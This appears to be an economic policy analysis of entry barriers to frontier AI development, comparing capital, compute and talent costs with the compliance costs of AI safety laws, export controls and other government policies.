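Venture investors put $330.9 billion into companies worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. The previous quarterly record, set in late 2021, was $210.8 billion. Three frontier developers raised 52% of the 2026 total. According to KPMG, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion. KPMG also says five American companies raised $188.6 billion, or 57% of the total, but those three and the driverless-car company Waymo, which raised $16 billion, already account for that whole sum. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

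Companies that raised venture capital for the first time got 4.4% of the total in the first quarter of 2026, down from 12% in 2023. Their share fell because the total grew so much. They received $14.6 billion in those three months, a rate of about $58 billion a year, which is more than they received in 2023 or 2024. These figures therefore do not establish that the big labs are taking money away from newcomers. But most of these companies will never train a frontier model, so funding for the few that want to could have fallen even as funding for the whole group rose.

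KPMG's experts differ in emphasis. In KPMG's American edition, Shivani Sopory, a US partner, thinks investors are backing the companies they expect to win rather than smaller players. Conor Moore, global head of KPMG Private Enterprise, says many companies are still raising money but the big three overshadow them.

An established developer can also pay for compute out of its sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). An entrant has to persuade investors to cover nearly all its costs until it has a model that customers will pay for.

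Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and it now spends that much about every four days. The price of chips is not a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense, because Anthropic pays it too. But Anthropic could start when frontier development cost far less and increase its revenue as costs rose, which no company starting in 2026 can do.

### What do experienced people cost?

Talent is harder to price, because pay offers are private and the people who talk about them have reasons to exaggerate. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that such offers were only for a small number of senior people. Epoch AI recounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also courted top researchers by delivering soup to them by hand and promising them "industry-leading levels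 of compute".

Company accounts are a better guide to the total cost. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, which was 23% of its expenses, and 59% on R&D compute. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff over nine months, which was 15% of its expenses, and 45% on R&D compute. At Anthropic, staff and all other costs besides compute were about 30% of spending in 2025. All three companies spent more on compute than on staff, but money may not be the main difficulty in hiring if very few people know how to do the work.

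No public count exists of people who have trained a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee in spring 2026. At annualised revenue of $30 billion to $45 billion, that implies between two and three thousand employees, which is a rough upper limit on how many people train models there, since only some employees do. Immigration rules also affect how many people with that experience a lab in a given country can hire.

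A company that lacks such people can try to hire a whole team. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. That August, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Each price included a licence, so it is unclear how much was paid for the people alone. Both deals also ended a young developer's efforts to build frontier models, so team hiring can hurt new developers as well as help them.

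### What makes entry cheaper?

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report that put the cost of training its DeepSeek-V3 model at $5.576 million, which made the spending described above look unnecessary. DeepSeek based the figure on 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. GPT-4.5 took about seventy times as many chip-hours, according to the middle estimate above.

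According to the same report, the figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries and the cost of running the model for users, and it assumed a rental price for the chips instead of using what DeepSeek had paid for them. If the final run used between 9.6% and 22.6% of the R&D compute, as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is roughly four to ten times the published figure, but still very little by American standards.

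DeepSeek benefited from a general trend in which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The usual estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is that this requirement fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about six a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

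MIRI's range is so high partly because it includes models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute for the capability they got. Almost any carefully developed later model looks efficient by comparison, so the lower figures are a better measure of how fast the best methods improve. An entrant may still care about the higher figures because it wants to know how cheaply it can match an existing model.

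Entrants can also run fewer experiments by learning from the leaders. They can read papers, hear rumours, study how a released model behaves or distil it by training on its outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. If imitation replaces much experimentation, a follower should use a larger share of its R&D compute for final training runs than a leader does. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they think three companies are too few to settle the question.

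A newcomer can skip even more of the work by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in its index of cyber capabilities, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's expenses were $312 million in the first half of 2025 and have probably grown a lot since, but OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute alone in 2025. Staying half a year behind the leading developers appears to cost a small fraction of what they spend.

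A small lab can gain only so much from better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. A lab with few chips may be unable to use such an improvement or even notice that it works. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. If they are right, the efficiency gains that help poorly funded entrants come largely from experiments run by rich incumbents.

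### Last year's frontier and today's

Whether entry is getting cheaper depends on the level of capability the entrant is aiming for. Suppose a frontier training run costs $400 million in year 0 and that cost doubles every year, as the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers did between 2019 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose also that better methods cut the cost of any given capability to a third each year, which is the older and more cautious estimate.

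| Cost of reaching | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier of year 0 | $400 million | $133 million | $44 million | $15 million |
| The frontier of the previous year | $67 million | $133 million | $267 million | $533 million |
| The current frontier | $400 million | $800 million | $1,600 million | $3,200 million |

Costs fall sharply for a company that only wants the capability of year 0. For example, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month.

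A company that wants to match the current frontier gets no such relief, because the incumbents use the better methods too and spend the savings on stronger models. Staying one year behind costs a sixth as much as leading, but that sixth doubles every year as well. In general, the cost in year t of being L years behind is

$400 million × 2^t / 6^L

where 6 is the growth rate of 2 multiplied by the efficiency gain of 3. A lab with a fixed budget of $67 million begins one year behind. By year 3, it is 2.2 years behind, even though its own models have improved every year.

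The result depends heavily on how fast costs grow. If the cost of a frontier run stopped rising, which is conceivable given the figures for GPT-5 and recent Claude models, matching the current frontier would still cost $400 million and matching the previous year's would cost $133 million. But if total compute budgets are the better guide, the relevant cost is roughly tripling every year. With the same threefold yearly efficiency gain, a lab on a fixed budget would then fall another half a year behind the frontier each year.

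Being a given number of months behind the best models also now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Customers who would have accepted a model six months behind in 2023 may be less willing to accept one now.

### Why no fixed share belongs to each barrier

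Capital buys compute, compute attracts researchers, and well-known researchers attract capital. Zuckerberg offered recruits compute as well as pay. Advanced Machine Intelligence, a young French lab founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Some companies supply both compute and capital. Cloud providers contributed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, according to AllMind.

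Having plenty of one input does not make up for lacking another. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented, but it used much of this for advertising and social media feeds and was still trying to catch up. xAI built Colossus 1, one of the world's largest data centres, and then agreed to rent all of it and part of its successor to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

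A simple model of research makes the dependence clear. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If an incumbent has 10 times an entrant's research labour and 100 times its R&D compute, it progresses about 28 times as fast. If the entrant matches the incumbent's compute first, its speed rises to 7.9 times its original level, and matching the labour then raises it to 28 times, so compute accounts for 26% of the improvement. If the entrant matches the labour first, its speed rises to only 3.5 times its original level, and compute accounts for the remaining 91%. Comparing logarithms instead puts compute's share at 62% in either order.

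All three percentages describe the same two companies. Tadepalli found a similar problem in a real estimate by the evaluator METR, which had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI itself. When Tadepalli allowed for the extra compute that Anthropic would have bought to make use of its faster researchers, AI's share fell below 50%.

Capital's share of the gap is even harder to determine, because capital pays for both labour and compute. An analyst who asks what the entrant could do with unlimited money might attribute nearly the whole gap to capital, while one who counts only the inputs that go directly into research would attribute none of it to capital.

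## How large are compliance costs beside the cost of entry?

In December 2023, the think tank The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimated that compliance would cost the developer of a general-purpose model 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and 0.07% at 10^26 FLOP. The estimate covered Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest text then under negotiation, and the final law is different. The Future Society wanted even stricter rules and cited the low percentages as a reason to adopt them, but it published its calculations, so readers can check them.

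### The 2023 forecast, line by line

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,333 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Total investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
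| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The first line pays for five extra staff for three months, on top of the safety testers a developer already employs. Three are operations or legal officers at €200,000 a year. Two are researchers at €424,906, the highest salary the authors found in Anthropic's job advertisements. A quarter of a year of their pay comes to

(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) ÷ 4 ≈ €362,500

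The Future Society assumed that every tenfold increase in training compute makes this work take a third longer, so it takes 5.33 months at 10^26 FLOP.

For the external evaluation, outside experts work ten days a month at $3,000 a day, one and a half of the developer's staff help them, and the evaluator charges a flat €30,000 for support. A one-month evaluation costs about €92,000. One model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation, which brings the expected cost to €101,162. At 10^26 FLOP, the evaluation lasts three months and costs about €216,000. Nine models in ten fail the first time, so the expected cost is 1.9 times that amount, or about €410,000.

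The documentation line comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which dealt with high-risk systems. The line combines €30,000 for technical documents with €330,000 for a quality management system, and it does not change with model size.

The compliance costs add up correctly, but the percentages depend heavily on which estimate of a model's cost they are measured against. The Future Society counted the price of buying all the chips plus a year of salaries, which came to €457 million for GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses an Epoch AI figure of $41 million for GPT-4's training run. Complying with Article 28b would have cost about €1.03 million for GPT-4, which is 0.22% of the first figure and 2.7% of the second.

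The same problem arises at 10^26 FLOP, where the compliance bill is €1.41 million, or about $1.5 million at the study's exchange rate. The *SB 53 FAQs* put the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars, while the rental prices used earlier for Heron give about $225 million. Compliance would equal roughly 2% of the cost of an $80 million run or 0.7% of a $225 million one. The second figure falls back to 0.07% when measured against the cost of all the developer's R&D compute, if the final run is only a tenth of that compute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that the models expected in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion each, which would put the share between 0.05% and 0.15%.

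The forecast is least convincing for small developers. Of the €61 million investment at 10^24 FLOP, €41 million is for staff, which The Future Society estimated by halving OpenAI's 2022 wage bill. A developer with a €5 million wage bill would invest about €24 million, and compliance would cost 3.4% of that. The same compliance bill would be 16% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3.

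However, the Act as passed requires much less of such a developer than Article 28b would have. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has only the Act's lighter duties, which do not include evaluations. Without the two evaluation items, the compliance cost falls by more than half.

### Estimates for the laws that passed

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with any of these laws. The EU's Code of Practice gives no figure either. It says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

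*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate for the AI Act, up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% comes from a study from 2021, when the Act was a proposal about high-risk systems and had no chapter on general-purpose models. If the compliance cost is fixed, the percentage also depends on the size of the project: €400,000 is about 17% of a €2.4 million project and 0.02% of a €2 billion one.

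The most specific numbers for American rules come from language models. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours complying with several rules would take. One was a California privacy rule that requires companies to assess the risks of processing personal data. The state's economists had estimated that this would take 120 hours in the first year. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250.

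Rinehart concludes that official figures are probably too low. The evidence for this is thin, because ChatGPT's range starts below the official figure and a chatbot asked to act as a compliance officer has never done the job. There is better evidence for his point that official estimates are unreliable. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The sums in dispute here are small, though. At the state's average wage of $56.40 an hour, 120 hours cost about $6,800 and 580 hours cost about $33,000.

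Rinehart also tested a more relevant federal rule, the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed for frontier developers under President Biden's executive order. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, across at most 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 and got 333 hours per company, compared with estimates of 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. But 333 is the lowest average that the official total allows, because 15 is the maximum number of companies. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours, not far from Claude's estimate.

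A few months later, Rinehart (2025) applied the method to the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. At $395 an hour, the market rate Rinehart found for outside software engineers, the upper estimate would rise to $1.1 million. These estimates are for the bill before its amendment, when it still required regular third-party audits. The final law should take fewer hours, but it makes large developers pay for the regulator.

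The Illinois audits are easier to price. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, describes four levels of assurance and gives loose estimates of their cost:

| Level | What the auditors do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a system over several weeks, relying largely on what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Spend months gathering direct evidence and reproducing results | $1 million or more |
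| 3 | Monitor the whole company continuously, for years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Look for deliberate deception, with checks built into the hardware | Several million dollars a year |

Illinois seems to require an audit near the lower end of the range. Auditors there check whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls "relatively modest". Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit, so a $1 million audit would cost them at most 0.2% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

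All these figures may overstate what the laws add for an incumbent. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Testing such a claim for Europe requires a comparison like the one in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which sets the safety measures in the code's third draft beside the leading companies' voluntary practices. A newcomer has no such practices yet, so it would have to pay for the whole programme, immediately in Europe and once it outgrows its exemption in the American states.

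Engine, which lobbies for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the main problem for startups that only build on other companies' models is inconsistency between state laws, because a company with users in a dozen states may face a dozen sets of obligations. Engine adds that frontier rules also affect startups that use the regulated models, but gives no figures. The effect through prices must be tiny, since Anthropic's prices would rise by less than 0.002% if it passed on the full cost of a $1 million audit.

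### Delay and other costs that the estimates omit

A lab that spends $1 billion a year spends about $83 million a month. If a rule delays the sale of its model by a month, and it has nothing else to sell, it needs another $83 million. That is about 55 times The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a 10^26 FLOP model. A delay of just over half a day would cost as much as the evaluations and paperwork combined.

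The sums are larger for an incumbent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 at $34 billion, or about $2.8 billion a month. Releasing a new model a month late would cost OpenAI less than that, because it would still be selling the old one and its researchers would still be working. A newcomer's researchers would also keep working, so even $83 million is probably too high.

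A lower figure comes from how quickly a model loses value. If better methods cut the cost of a given capability to a third each year, that cost falls 8.7% in a month. Heron's $250 million training run would then lose about $22 million of its value during a month's wait, assuming its competitors do not have to wait as well. The range from $22 million to $83 million is wide, but even the lower figure is about 14 times the compliance bill.

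The Future Society's assumptions imply a long delay, but it did not estimate what that delay would cost. A three-month evaluation with a 90% chance of one repeat takes 5.7 months on average, and Article 28b required compliance before a model went on sale. If none of that time overlapped with other work, the delay would cost the $1 billion lab about $475 million. Some overlap is likely, and the American laws in force do not require anyone to wait for approval. A developer may still choose to launch later in Europe while it works out its obligations there.

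The Future Society counted only evaluations, documentation and quality management, so it also left out security. Protecting model weights from a well-equipped thief could cost far more than documenting that protection. But a developer has good commercial reasons to protect its weights anyway, so only the extra protection it buys because of regulation is a compliance cost.

Fines are easier to include if one guesses how likely they are. Heron could owe up to €15 million under the EU Act. If it puts the chance of paying the maximum at 5%, the expected cost is €750,000, about half the entire compliance bill that The Future Society estimates.

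Legal uncertainty is behind much of the opposition to the Illinois audits. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet a developer without a proper audit could face penalties of up to $3 million. Later, when requesting a veto, NetChoice (2026) predicted that this would discourage investment in Illinois and perhaps across the country. The NYU centre finds the objection weak, because the audits do not begin until 2028 and the law will encourage people to develop standards and train auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would both have to hire these auditors, endorsed the bill, so they did not think the task impossible.

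Compliance also takes up the attention of managers and researchers. Five people working on evaluations for 5.33 months are 10% of the staff at a 50-person lab but 0.2% at a company of 2,500. Hourly wages don't reflect this difference, because a young lab that loses two of its best researchers to compliance work may be unable to afford replacements.

### Whom would a small cost stop?

A rule stops a company from entering only if the company would otherwise have entered and the rule's cost is larger than its expected gain. Economists call a company with very little to gain a marginal entrant. Take a startup that must spend $1.19 billion and has a 10% chance of building a business worth $12 billion. Its expected gain is

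0.10 × $12 billion − $1.19 billion = $10 million

A compliance bill of $1.5 million would not stop this startup, but a month's delay, at a cost of $83 million, would. Slightly more pessimism from investors would also keep it out, even without a rule. If they put the chance of success at 9.9%, a tenth of a percentage point lower, the expected gain would be −$2 million. That small change lowers the expected gain by $12 million, eight times the compliance bill, and nobody can estimate a new AI lab's odds that precisely.

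This is the best reason to expect that paperwork alone deters few frontier developers, though it doesn't prove that it deters none. Schmalensee's model gives a rough idea of the odds. In his example, the market has room for two entrants if each one's sunk cost, F, is between 0.04 and 0.0625. If F is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a rule that raises it by 0.07% will remove an entrant in about 0.2% of cases, a rule that raises it by 1.34% will do so in 3.7%, and a rule that raises it by 25% will do so in 56%.

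The chance in a real market could be higher, since several potential entrants may expect so little profit that a small cost would stop them all. It could also be lower. If every serious contender expects either a large profit or a large loss, even a fairly expensive rule might not change anyone's decision.

The timing of a cost matters as well as its size. The Illinois audit applies only after a company reaches $500 million in revenue. If a startup has a 10% chance of getting there, a $1 million annual audit has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, and the startup wouldn't start paying for some time. A startup has to pay for a required pre-release test even if nobody later buys the model, so the test deters entry more than an audit at the same price.

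### At what point would regulation rival compute?

Legislators have considered much stricter rules than those in force. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with fines set as a percentage of computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's original bill had similar fines, starting at 5% of compute costs and rising to 15% for later violations. Under that bill, Heron, with its $250 million training run, could have owed $12.5 million for a first violation and $37.5 million for another, whereas it owes no fine under the final New York law.

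Requiring a licence or an approval before release would be a much bigger change because Heron would have to wait for it. The next table assumes that Heron spends $1 billion a year, has no other product, and pays $5 million for an application and a thorough audit. The final column uses the higher estimate of its R&D compute, $2.5 billion.

| Rule | Direct cost | Cost of waiting | Total as share of final training run | Total as share of R&D compute |
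|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAISE bill, highest estimate of hours at a lawyer's wage | $0.3 million | None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Article 28b, The Future Society's estimate | $1.5 million | None | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Approval that takes 1 month | $5 million | $83 million | 35% | 3.5% |
| Approval that takes 3 months | $5 million | $250 million | 102% | 10% |
| Approval that takes 6 months | $5 million | $500 million | 202% | 20% |
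| Approval that takes 12 months | $5 million | $1,000 million | 402% | 40% |

A three-month wait would cost Heron as much as its final training run, and a wait of about two and a half years would cost as much as all its R&D compute. In Schmalensee's model, though, a rule can have a large effect even if it costs much less than compute. Raising F by 20%, as a six-month wait does here, removes an entrant in 46% of cases.

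One can also compare a wait with a year's compute bill, and then the size of the lab drops out. Let s be the share of its spending that goes on compute and w the share that is wasted while it waits. The two costs are equal when the wait in months is

12 × s ÷ w

If a regulatory delay wasted everything a lab spent while waiting, the loss would equal a year of compute spending after 5.4 months for a lab with MiniMax's mix of spending, 7 months with Z.ai's and 8.4 months with Anthropic's. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures count only R&D compute. If half the work could usefully continue, these periods would double. A compliance programme that caused no delay would have to cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to rival compute costs at a lab that spends $1 billion, and no estimate for the current laws comes close to that.

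An approval rule would also favor incumbents, because they could sell their existing models while they waited for approval, whereas a newcomer would have no income. This advantage would shrink if the first product of a new kind waited longest, as with medical devices.

A shortage of auditors could make developers wait even if models themselves needed no licence. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). If only a few organisations obtained licences, developers might have to queue for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises policymakers to watch for such bottlenecks, and considers its third level of audit very difficult today and its fourth infeasible. A law that required a fourth-level audit before release would therefore prevent all developers,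 including incumbents, from releasing new models, however much they were willing to pay.

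## Does government policy also shape the compute, capital and talent barriers?

Governments influence what chips, capital and researchers cost, mostly through policies that have little to do with model safety. Safety rules impose duties on developers because their models could cause serious harm. Export controls, grid tariffs and visa fees don't impose such duties, but they may do more to determine who reaches the frontier. Researchers who count all these policies as "regulation" could find a large effect and attribute it to the wrong law, while those who count them all as "compute, capital and talent" could conclude that governments hardly matter.

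### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though the strictness has varied. In January 2026, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, eased the controls on Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Officials would now review licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming a refusal. In November, the bureau issued a rule on rented computing power. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it gives national security as the reason and says the rule should stop people getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries.

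According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Heron's training run would take more than 18 years on that many chips.

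The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian startup building a cluster in São Paulo therefore needs a licence that an American incumbent building in the same city may not. This is a barrier even by Stigler's narrow definition, and none of the American safety laws favours incumbents so directly.

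Chinese developers have for years blamed chip shortages for holding them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. In its report on *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. When it launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller one, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan. In November it limited non-paying users to save computing power, according to Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026).

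The chip shortage is probably real, because cutting off users harms a company, even one that may prefer to blame its chips rather than its researchers. The price of V4-Pro is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent a month after the launch and did not confirm whether more chips had arrived.

DeepSeek nevertheless got close to the frontier. Its technical report put V4 about three to six months behind the best American models, according to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026). Gordon suggests that scarcity may have helped by forcing Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

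Chinese developers may also have had better chips than the controls allow. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, and found numerical patterns that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026. The patterns arise when a model's initial weights are created, so they don't prove that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. According to Gordon, DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's chips to train V4. But The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang later told investors he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with investors, discussed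 in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is a large amount, but OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Export controls seem to have limited the scale at which Chinese developers can work, but not to have kept them out.

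The November rule could have a larger effect. Overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power, according to an estimate in Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), *Jensen Huang is back*. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, a developer that lost 30% of its compute but kept all its researchers would progress about 15% more slowly. Moonshot expects a greater slowdown if it loses all its overseas compute, with the time between its major releases growing from six months to potentially a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Under the formula, a developer would have to lose nearly four-fifths of its compute to progress half as fast, so Moonshot presumably relies on foreign data centres much more than the average Chinese firm.

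An analyst interviewed by Kok and colleagues considers startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent computing capacity from rivals. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested early in data centres in China. An American rule aimed at China may therefore protect established Chinese companies from new Chinese competitors.

The American rule's effect will still be hard to measure. Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's improved safeguards against distillation, which are private barriers. Beijing had also withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s. Comparing Chinese release dates before and after 19 November would not separate the rule's effect from the effects of the safeguards and Beijing's decision.

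### Electricity, visas, mergers and public computers

Data centres need grid connections, and American regulators are changing the rules for getting them. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that major grid operators' connection rules appeared inadequate for data centres (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). It ordered six operators to reform or justify their tariffs (Industrial Info Resources, *FERC to RTOs*). One of them, PJM, runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. In October, the commission rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation, partly because the plan appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, the operators proposed changes including a single one-year review of connection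 requests at PJM and, elsewhere, rules under which large users bring their own generating capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

A startup that rents chips doesn't apply for a grid connection itself, but slow connections raise the price it pays for compute. If delays added 10% to the price of a chip-hour, Heron's $250 million training run would cost $25 million more, about 17 times The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a model of that size. A requirement to supply generating capacity would also favour companies that can finance a power station. These decisions are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on entry.

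Visa rules affect the supply of researchers. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for one year. The H-1B is the usual visa for skilled employees. A lab that hired 20 researchers this way would pay $2 million, again more than The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs. The fee is small compared with what top researchers earn, so a visa refusal or a long wait probably does more harm.

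DeepSeek's history suggests that an entrant can sometimes do without foreign experience. Liang said in the 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from overseas. But money later became a problem for DeepSeek because it needed to keep its researchers. It sought outside funding partly to stop rivals from poaching them, according to a Financial Times report that Gordon cites. It raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in May 2026, 40% of it from Liang himself, according to The Low Down.

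Merger control can help or hinder entry. Britain's competition regulator reviewed Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger and cleared it in September 2024. Blocking such deals would keep a young developer independent, if it could survive, but would also make starting one less attractive. Suppose the earlier startup, with its expected gain of $10 million, also had a 20% chance of failing to build a large business but selling its technology and team for $650 million. That would raise its expected gain by $130 million. A strict merger policy that prohibited the sale would remove this increase, and so might stop a startup that no safety law would have stopped.

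Governments can also lower the compute barrier. SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, though this provision depends on funding from the legislature. The law therefore adds a small regulatory barrier and may lower the larger compute barrier, so a study of "the effect of SB 53" would combine both effects.

Europe is further ahead on public compute. When the French startup Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy, for resources and help. The EU has since set up "AI factories", which give startups access to such machines. JUPITER in Germany, one of the largest, has about 24,000 chips comparable to H100s. Heron's training run would take up the whole machine for seven months, leaving nothing for other users. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around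 100,000 advanced chips each, which could each finish the run in under two months. Public compute has helped a company get started, but at its present scale it won't take many to the frontier.

### When a safety rule works through investors

The policies above change the cost of inputs without being safety rules. A safety rule can also change the supply of an input, even before it takes effect. Investors who expect it to reduce a lab's profits may put in less money, and some labs never start. Capital is then a mediator, a factor through which the rule acts. But investors also withdraw for other reasons, so capital carries the influence of market trends too:

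safety rule → investors expect lower profits → less funding → fewer labs

market downturn → less funding → fewer labs

If the downturn coincides with the rule, it confounds the comparison. The rule can also affect entry directly, because compliance work may stop a lab that has funding.

Export controls are an example of the first kind of path. After the November rule, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to Kok and colleagues. A study that compared only developers with equal funding and equal numbers of chips would miss most of the rule's effect.

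Suppose each $1 billion of investment in a region pays for two new labs a year. The region announces a safety test, which leads investors to withhold $1 billion. A market downturn removes another $1 billion in the same year. Compliance costs then stop one lab that had raised the money.

| | Funding | New labs |
|---|---|---|
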